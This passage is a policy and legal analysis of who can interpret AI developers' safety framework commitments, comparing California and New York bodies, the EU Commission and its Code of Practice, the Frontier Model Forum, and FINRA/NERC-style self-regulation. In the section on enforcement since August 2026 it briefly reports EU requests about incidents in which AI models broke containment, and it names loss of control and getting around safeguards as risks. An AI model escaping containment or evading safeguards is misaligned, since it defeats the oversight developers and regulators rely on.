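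There are also reasonable arguments for waiting. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the same difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Acting too soon may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with developers designing their own safety practices and public bodies checking the results.

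The Carnegie report describes how detailed frameworks are as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. Justin Curl, who writes about AI and law, has argued for issuing official definitions early. The two issues are connected because a more detailed framework leaves less to interpret later.

Consider three ways to write the same promise:

| Wording | Can an outsider check it? | Will it last? |
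|---|---|---|
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards." | Hardly | Indefinitely, since it commits the company to so little |
| "Outside experts will attack the safeguards for 200 hours before release." | Yes | Until testing methods change |
| "We will treat a model as dangerous unless tests we publish in advance show otherwise." | Mostly | Through several changes of method |

The last version specifies the decision but leaves the measurement flexible. People could still dispute what the tests show, but the company couldn't reverse the burden of proof after seeing the results. Officials could require this kind of detail now, without waiting for better science. New York's office can probably do so under the words "in detail". California would need new legislation, or a judge who finds the same requirement in the word "describes".

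The review schedule supports Curl's side of the argument. Developers in both states must review their frameworks at least once a year, and a company can adopt an official definition fairly easily during a review. If the definition comes after the company has released several models under its own reading, it would imply that the company has been breaking the law. Delay could also spread the problem to other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of a consensus on published frameworks. Any state that copies California's wording will also copy its gaps.

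### The state bodies compared

Only New York's office has both a general power to make rules and responsibility for the whole law. The comparison below uses the six tests to assess that office and the others, and includes Illinois's auditors because they will do some of the same work.

| Interpreter | Legal power | Expertise | Independence | Open procedure | Court review | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
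| California attorney general | Can sue, but can't write rules under SB 53 | Mainly legal | Strong; voters elect him | Public once he files a case | Yes | Slow; acts after a suspected breach |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reporting only | Sees confidential incident and risk reports | Strong towards developers | Public regulations, confidential reports | Yes, for regulations | No power to answer framework questions |
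| California Department of Technology | Recommends three definitions | Must consider input from academics and industry | Strong towards developers | Reports to the legislature | Nothing binding to review | Yearly |
| California Government Operations Agency | Sets criteria for verifiers | Has drawn on outside experts | Answers to the governor | Must publish its criteria | Probably | Criteria due by May 2027 |
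| New York's office | Can write rules to implement the act | New; its department knows cybersecurity | Developers pay for it but can't withhold the fee | Public comment on rules | Yes | Probably months for each rule |
| New York attorney general | Can sue, but can't write rules under the act | New AI unit | Strong; voters elect her | Public once she files a case | Yes | Slow; acts after a suspected breach |
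| Illinois auditors | Persuasive at most | Varies by firm | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on what they publish | A judge can disagree | Yearly |

Lack of expertise may be the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, but the states have to compete with AI companies for experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

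## Can the European Commission settle what the AI Act and its Code of Practice require?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, both enforces the EU's rules for the most advanced AI models and publishes its own interpretation of them. It does both through its AI Office. Neither California nor New York has combined the two jobs in this way.

The Commission can commit itself to an interpretation of the Act and the Code, and developers have good reasons to follow it. But it can't bind the EU's courts, and it has so far left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

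### Four kinds of text

The AI Act became law in 2024. It calls developers "providers" and puts its heaviest duties on those whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the risk of serious harm spreading widely across the EU. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure cybersecurity, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but doesn't define "adequate".

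| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The European Parliament and national governments | Developers, the Commission and the courts |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The Commission itself, within limits |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Nobody by law, though signatories promise to follow it |
| Judgments on what the Act means | The Court of Justice | Every court and authority in the EU |

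The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly explain which models and companies the Act covers. For example, the Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which the Commission turned into a rough test. A model qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A developer can still argue that its model is an exception.

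### Why the Commission has to respect its own guidelines

Only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A developer can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court (the lower EU court) and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A national court can also refer a question to the Court of Justice during a case.

Two older judgments show why guidelines matter in the meantime. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Commission had fined a cartel of district heating pipe makers, calculating the fines under guidelines it had published after most of the misconduct. The Court of Justice held that such guidelines are not rules of law, but that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing them and announcing that it will apply them. If it departs from them in a particular case, it must give reasons compatible with equal treatment, or a court can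 annul its decision.

If the Commission published guidelines stating that 200 hours of outside testing makes safeguards adequate, it could not then fine a developer that had done 200 hours merely because an official would have preferred 300. It could raise the figure for later models, but it is less clear whether it could apply the new figure to models already on the market. The pipe makers lost a similar argument because the Court thought they should have foreseen a change, but their case was about the size of a fine, not what the law prohibited.

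In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium sought compensation for a hand disease, relying on two Commission recommendations about occupational illness. The Court held that recommendations create no enforceable rights, but that national courts must consider them, especially when they supplement binding EU rules. Guidelines are not formally recommendations, but they serve much the same purpose, so a national judge would probably consider them too. This will matter mainly in private lawsuits, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

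The Commission's guidelines therefore bind it to some degree as enforcer, and courts find them persuasive. But they can't protect a developer if the Court of Justice later decides that the Commission's reading was too generous.

### Who wrote the Code, and what does signing it do?

The Act is too general to tell a developer how to run a risk assessment, so it provides for a more detailed code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). After three drafts, they published the final text on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

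The AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assess whether the Code covers the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that they found it does. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can withdraw at any time. The main benefit, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that the Commission will focus on whether a signatory adheres to the Code, instead of asking it to prove compliance with the Act some other way. A developer that doesn't sign may have to compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

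The Code gives developers less protection than a safe harbor would. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission could still conclude that a developer had followed the Code but broken the law, although *Dansk Rørindustri* would require it to explain its reasoning carefully. Developers can rely on the Code until a harmonized standard, a technical standard with stronger legal effect, replaces it.

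Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also gave the Commission two stronger options. It could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, though it is unclear from the Act whether this would bind companies that never signed. Or it could write common rules if the code wasn't finished by August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Since the AI Office found the Code adequate, the second option would require it to reverse that assessment. The Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

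The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. If the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a developer could refuse. But in the introduction to the safety and security chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The AI Office can therefore change how signatories should read a word in the Code without asking them to sign again. No California official has comparable influence over the wording of a safety framework.

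### When is a systemic risk "acceptable"?

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The word "acceptable" comes from the Code's drafters, since Article 55 of the Act only requires developers to "assess and mitigate" these risks. The Code's glossary doesn't define "acceptable", but it defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as the criteria a developer sets in its own framework to decide whether risks are acceptable.

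The measures that follow require every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory must define tiers, which are levels of danger like OpenAI's "High" and "Critical". The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a level the current model has not reached. For other risks, a signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

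The developer then explains how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for several kinds of doubt:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have missed part of what it can already do.
- Somebody may get around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets its cyber tier to start when a model succeeds in 50% of a set of simulated attacks. Its new model succeeds in 40%, but on earlier models, outside experts scored about 15 points higher than the company's own testers. If the developer adds 15 points as its margin, the model has reached the tier. A competitor with the same threshold and results might argue that its testing has improved and that five points is enough, which would leave its model below the tier. Both companies chose the 50% threshold themselves, and both would have to justify their margins, but the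 Code doesn't provide a figure that would show which margin is right.

Under the Code's appendices, testers must work at least as skillfully as the attackers the developer is worried about, and the drafters suggest that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found none or the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So for less capable models, "acceptable" means something close to no more dangerous than models that were already on the market.

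| What the Code settles | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|
| Which four risks every signatory must assess | Where each tier begins |
| Tiers must be measurable | Which tests measure them |
| There must be a margin for doubt | How large the margin is |
| Outsiders must usually test the model | Which qualified outsiders do it |
| The developer can't proceed if the risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |

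The drafters defined some terms precisely. For instance, developers must protect their models against hackers outside government, and the glossary describes these attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Security engineers can design a defense against that. The drafters gave no comparable definition for the probability of a catastrophe, which developers may estimate in words such as "moderate".

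The Code would have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute but not resolved it. OpenAI had weak evidence about the model's autonomy, and a safety margin would have made that doubt count against release to some degree. But a framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, so a table might still pass even if it is unclear whether one capability or two triggers a safeguard.

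Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission could avoid the ambiguity, because the duty to mitigate comes from the Act. It wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI had misread its own table, and could argue that the safeguards fell short on either reading. A developer also has to send the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, including a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, but the justification must still arrive on time. The AI Office sees the report with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public gets a summary at most.

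### Outsiders have started to fill the gaps

Measure 7.1 of the Code requires developers to describe how they want a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and "the system prompt", the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organization GovAI, Chan (2026) asks how detailed the principles must be and which system prompt the drafters meant, since one model may be used with several.

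Chan takes the requirement's purpose to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit its model's risks. He concludes that a principle needs every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk. "Do not comply with requests for obtaining CBRN weapons" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the model may give general information about such weapons. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In his view, developers must also explain how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, but only the significant ones. OpenAI's published specification, for example, has more than 30 principles, so describing every possible conflict would take hundreds of entries.

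Chan concludes that developers must submit the system prompts for all their own products that use the model. xAI's Grok 4 had different system prompts in its chat app and in the version for programmers, and only the chat app's prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when someone demanded a partisan answer. An official who saw only the programmers' prompt would miss a possible safeguard against manipulation.

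This reading is sensible, and the Code supports the method because signatories agree to interpret it according to its purpose. But the reading has no official status, and it replaces one vague word with another, so officials would argue about which effects are "significant" instead of what "specify" means. METR (2025) offers a more practical form of interpretation, a template for a safety framework based mainly on the Code. The template includes sample wording for developers to adapt and a warning that it may not fully comply.

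In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It then compares practices in other dangerous industries and ends with a checklist.

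Commitment 8 was already one of the clearer parts of the Code. Under it, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. If explaining that commitment took a whole report, explaining "acceptable" will take more. It is also doubtful whether signatories have to follow the checklist, since the Commission published it as a report and not as formal guidelines.

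### What has happened since August 2026

The European Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Before August, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission says these are still its first choice and that its formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

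The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in these matters, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" approach before August. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

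The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about recent loss-of-control incidents. The requests covered every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed questions. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published any decision that a developer had broken the rules, so no formal ruling had tested the meaning of "acceptable".

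The AI Office also chairs a taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could feed into risk assessments. The taskforce could settle small questions quickly, but only signatories take part, and a common understanding among them would not bind a court.

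A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act but not the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

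It was unclear how the Act could be enforced over the July break-in at Hugging Face because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

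The Code, however, covers development before release, and it commits signatories to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Only one of OpenAI's two models was already on the market. A developer could reasonably argue that a voluntary code can't extend the Act to testing that the Act exempts. The Commission could address this argument in guidelines, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

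### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went beyond the Act's scope, according to the compliance site GPAI Safeguards. Trade groups for other technology companies had complained about an earlier draft, particularly the burden of external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

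The official reply, which the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, is that the Code helps developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". That is formally true because signing is voluntary, but it is less convincing in practice. A company that doesn't sign must still show how it complies, and the Commission suggests doing so by comparing itself with the Code.

Meta's complaint is strongest on external testing. The Act's introductory text mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives, while the Code normally requires external testing for new frontier models. But Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art". If most leading developers use external testers because they signed the Code, external testing may become part of the state of the art, and Meta would then have to meet that standard under the Act.

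When the drafters published the final text, Benifei said that developers had already won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold it, according to IAPP, a privacy and AI governance association.

### The Commission and the courts compared

| Test | The Commission and its AI Office | The EU courts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can order changes and impose fines; guidelines limit its own discretion | The Court of Justice gives the final reading |
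| Expertise | A small technical staff and a scientific panel | Mainly legal |
| Independence | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Strong |
| Open procedure | Public drafts of the Code, but confidential reports and private dialogues | Published judgments with reasons |
| Court review | Yes | An appeal from the General Court on points of law |
| Speed | Can talk to a developer before release; formal guidance takes months | Usually more than a year, and often several |

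EU courts decide for themselves what a law means, but they usually overturn complex technical assessments only for clear errors. The Commission would therefore have an advantage in a dispute over whether a test was good enough, provided it had the experts to assess the test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

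Political pressure is harder to fix by hiring. The AI Office is part of the Commission. According to the investigation that Uuk summarizes, the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September whether to toughen AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Leaders who might hesitate to fine an American company could also hesitate to publish a strict reading of the rules.

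The Commission could narrow the largest gap in the Code without a new law by publishing guidelines on how large a safety margin should be for each of the four risks, or on the evidence a developer needs before it treats a capability as absent. Signatories have already agreed to read the Code in line with such guidance. A numerical limit on acceptable risk would be more contentious, because developers could argue in court that the Commission was making law rather than interpreting it.

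## Could AI companies interpret their own commitments through an industry body?

Six of the companies that publish safety frameworks already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that could write common definitions for them. Its members fund and run it, and it identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps members warn each other about threats. The companies could start using a Forum definition of "sufficient" as soon as they agreed on one, but no enforcer or court would have to accept it. In US stockbroking and electricity, industry bodies issue binding interpretations, but Congress has made a federal agency supervise them.

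### Who runs the Forum?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a member must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for handling those models' risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows that each member company has one seat on the board and that policy executives hold most of the seats. When the founders announced the Forum, they promised an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only an executive director and the members' board.

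The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a very good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. The Forum therefore can't afford many engineers of its own and depends on experts from the companies.

The Frontier Model Forum has still published a lot. Its *Publications* page lists four technical reports between April and August 2025, on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, designing safeguards and using outside assessors. Much of this work is descriptive. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) examines how members choose which risks to cover and where to set thresholds, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards members use or are researching, with their known limits. More recently, the Forum proposed a common scale for rating the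 severity of jailbreaks, as reported in Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

### What one report defines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* came out in February 2026, the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. It is based on discussions among experts from the member companies, and it identifies an "emerging consensus" on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

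| Question | What the Forum settles | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whose attacks matter? | Mainly those of low-skilled attackers | Whether to set a threshold for skilled attackers too |
| When is help "significant"? | When it "meaningfully" reduces the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs | How large the reduction must be |
| When is an attack autonomous? | When the model runs it from start to finish without human intervention | Whether an attack that is mostly automated counts |
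| What is a target with "state of the art" security? | Nothing yet | Which defenses the target must have |
| When has a model crossed a threshold? | The company should decide on evidence | How much evidence it needs |

The Forum acknowledges that the ambiguity of "significant" leaves developers to use their own judgment, which makes it hard to compare companies. It writes that a consensus on the word "may be useful".

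Four of the Forum's members could agree on every test result for a model and still classify it differently, because their thresholds, which the Forum lists side by side, use different terms. For example, a model might help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them, but be unable to break into a fully patched corporate network by itself. It would probably cross Amazon's threshold, which covers "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person. It would not cross Meta's first threshold, which requires an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the help was "sufficient" to add harm at a severe scale, and Anthropic whether the model could "significantly enhance" sophisticated, destructive attacks.

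### How industry guidance could acquire legal weight

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but doesn't require the developer to adopt them. A company could probably satisfy this part of the law by explaining that it had read the Forum's guidance and preferred its own method.

The guidance has much more force if a company writes it into its framework. Suppose the Forum defined "long-range autonomy" as the ability to complete half of a named set of week-long tasks, and OpenAI promised to use that definition. The attorney general could then sue if OpenAI used an easier test. The legal force would come from OpenAI's promise, and OpenAI could remove the definition by amending its framework.

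Even without a promise, a judge interpreting "autonomy" might look at how the industry uses the word. A Forum definition from before the dispute would be fairly good evidence. It could also help a company show that a mistaken statement about its compliance was reasonable, which is one of the two conditions for SB 53's good-faith exception.

But SB 53 doesn't define "industry consensus", and the six member companies aren't the whole industry. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. The members could also agree on a very demanding definition of "significant" help. Each could then release more models without special safeguards and cite the consensus when somebody complained.

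### Can competitors judge one another?

The Forum would interpret the commitments with knowledge that no regulator has. Its members run the tests, and in March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Their engineers would know at once if a proposed definition relied on a test that had become useless for the latest models.

It could also work quickly. It produced its four technical reports of 2025 in less than four months, without a statutory timetable or a public comment period. Answering a question about one ambiguous table should take less time.

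Deciding disputes is a different job, though, and the Forum's list of publications through July 2026 contains no ruling on any member's framework. If the Forum had taken up the GPT-5.3-Codex question, five of its six board members would have worked for OpenAI's competitors. They might have been too strict, because a delay would have helped their own companies, or too lenient, because OpenAI would judge their models next. Thomas thinks rivalry helps enforcement because some company will always gain from holding the others to a particular rule. That is plausible if independent staff investigate and decide, but less reassuring if the rivals vote.

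The Forum has no power over companies that aren't members, and a member that disliked a decision could leave. It also has no procedure for an outsider like the Midas Project to file a question and get a reasoned answer.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept common technical standards if the standards help competition more than they harm it. Courts are much harder on agreements to sell less or delay products, and good intentions don't necessarily help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

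An interpretation can be an antitrust violation too. In the early 1970s Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler a short time after its water ran low. An executive of the leading competitor was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler safety code. He helped draft a question about delays, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The Forum would face the same danger if a member's employee wrote a definition that a rival's model did not meet.

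AI companies are now being sued over a broader alleged agreement to slow AI development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed with each other, since competitors may lawfully express the same opinion in public. Regular private meetings about safety would give a plaintiff more evidence of an agreement.

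Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Forum's director, Meserole, likewise told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), that companies need clear guidance about which security information antitrust law lets them share.

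The experts' answer is probably enough for definitions, but it is not enough for a decision to delay a particular model. Regulators could tell companies that they may agree on what "autonomy" means if they publish their reasons and leave each developer free to use another definition. The line between definitions and decisions is unclear, however, because companies tie releases to these words. If all six companies agreed that "sufficient" safeguards require 200 hours of outside testing, and enforced that definition against each other, they would have agreed to delay their products. A nonbinding arrangement is therefore the safest under antitrust law.

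### FINRA: when does an interpretation need approval?

A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a public agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. A firm that deals in shares with the public generally has to join, and expulsion can put it out of business. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews FINRA's rules and can change them.

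Congress also had to stop FINRA from changing its rules by "interpreting" them. Under the SEC's Rule 19b-4, a general statement to members about what an existing rule means counts as a proposed rule change unless the existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies it. FINRA then has to file the statement with the SEC. In an AI version of this system, a rule might require "extended testing by outside experts":

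| What the industry body announces | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| A developer's own employees are not "outside experts". | Nothing, because the rule already implies this |
| Former employees are not "outside experts" until a year after they leave. | File the reading with the agency. It could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend it within 60 days. |
| Developers must also publish the experts' full report. | Propose a new rule. The agency would invite comments and then approve or reject it. |

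The SEC normally decides on a new rule within 45 days of publishing the proposal, but it can take up to 240. The middle row is useful because it lets the industry body answer a question quickly while the agency keeps control, though people will argue about which row a statement belongs in.

Courts have enforced the filing requirement. FINRA's predecessor disciplined a broker for taking payments from companies in return for quoting prices for their shares. In *General Bond & Share Co. v. SEC* (1994), a federal appeals court threw out that charge because the organization had never filed its interpretation of the rule with the SEC. The organization later adopted a formal rule banning such payments.

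### NERC: how the electricity industry answers a question

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the power grid running, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC has a formal procedure for interpreting a single requirement. Duke Energy, a large utility, used this procedure in 2010.

At the time, utilities had to identify and protect computers "essential to the operation" of critical facilities such as control centers. Duke asked whether a computer counted as "essential" if employees could use it to operate a facility but the facility could run without it.

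1. **Request.** Anybody whom the reliability of the grid directly and materially affects may ask what a requirement means.
2. **Screening.** A NERC committee can refuse a question if the answer is plain from the text, if it would require changing the standard, or if the company really wants approval for its own way of complying. Duke's question was about the meaning of a word, so it could go ahead.
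3. **Drafting.** A team of experts from the industry writes an answer. They decided that "essential" meant necessary, so a computer that was merely useful didn't count.
4. **Comment and vote.** NERC publishes the draft for comment. Industry participants then vote in groups, such as utilities and large customers, and the answer needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
5. **NERC's board.** If the board adopts the answer, NERC sends it to FERC.
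6. **FERC.** The agency approves the interpretation or sends it back.

In March 2013, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sent back the industry's reading because it would have left unprotected the laptops that employees could use to control the grid remotely. The grid could run without any one of these laptops, but a hacker who took over a laptop could do as much damage as one who got into the control room.

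The utilities had a sensible linguistic argument, since "essential" does normally mean necessary. They also had a financial interest in the answer, because every computer on the list cost them money to protect. FERC looked at the requirement's purpose, but a judge who had only the text might well have sided with the industry.

NERC eventually solved the problem by replacing the word. In November 2013 FERC approved a new version of the standards, which covers a device if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Duke's question had taken almost three years and produced no approved answer, and the new definition settled the matter a few months later. Other requests have ended in approval, but even a quick one would probably be too slow for an AI developer.

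NERC's screening rule would be worth copying. Under that rule, an industry body would have accepted the main question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which was whether a safeguard depends on one capability or two. It would have declined to tell OpenAI whether its test results were good enough for a release.

FINRA and NERC interpret common rules that they wrote themselves, but each AI developer has its own framework. An industry body interpreting six sets of promises would need to know what each company meant by its wording, which is exactly what the companies would dispute. It would do better to write common definitions first, which the agency would also need to approve.

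### Can a private body use public power?

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private organizations, and courts are still working out where that limit lies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided on them.

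In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would close the firm before any public official had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it let the rest of FINRA's case continue. The Supreme Court declined to review it. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further because he thought FINRA was using government power without the controls the Constitution puts on government.

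In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set a charge on phone companies. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. The company could make the estimates because it answered to the commission, which made the final decision.

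Three days later, the Court set aside several rulings about the private authority that regulates horse racing and told the appeals courts to reconsider them. Those courts had disagreed about whether the Federal Trade Commission had enough control over the authority's enforcement. *Consumers' Research* may not resolve that disagreement, because it involved estimating a budget rather than punishing trainers.

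It seems fairly clear that the Forum can publish any definition it likes, because nobody has to follow it, and that a private body's definition can bind developers if a public agency approves it first. If the body also wants to stop a release or expel a developer, the developer will probably be entitled to a prompt public review before it loses its business.

As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out, a private regulator with little supervision exercises public power without answering to the public, while one with a lot of supervision acquires the approvals and delays it was supposed to avoid. Cato notes that the SEC's control over stockbrokers' self-regulation has grown since the 1930s, largely because Congress found gaps. Cato would let private bodies develop tests and audit companies, but would either leave penalties and decisions to block a release to government or let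 them take effect only after a prompt, independent review by an agency.

### What a statute would need

Thomas has worked out the most detailed design. Some parts of it matter particularly for interpretation:

- **Compulsory membership.** Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the rules. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because existing members might use it to keep out rivals or burden them.
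- **An independent majority.** Governors from outside the industry would outnumber the industry's by two or three. Developers would elect the industry's governors together instead of each appointing one, as they do at the Forum.
- **A supervisor that can act itself.** FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but can't write one if the proposal is poor. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and write its own rule if the industry missed it or responded inadequately.
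- **Appeals.** A developer could go to the body's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.
- **Money.** A charge on companies that provide computing power would pay for the staff, so no single developer could threaten the budget.
- **An antitrust exception** for safety coordination.

A statute would also have to specify whom an approved interpretation protects, which Thomas doesn't discuss. A developer that followed the interpretation would gain little if California's attorney general still sued it under SB 53. Congress could make the interpretation a safe harbor against state enforcers, but the states would lose a good deal of control over their own laws.

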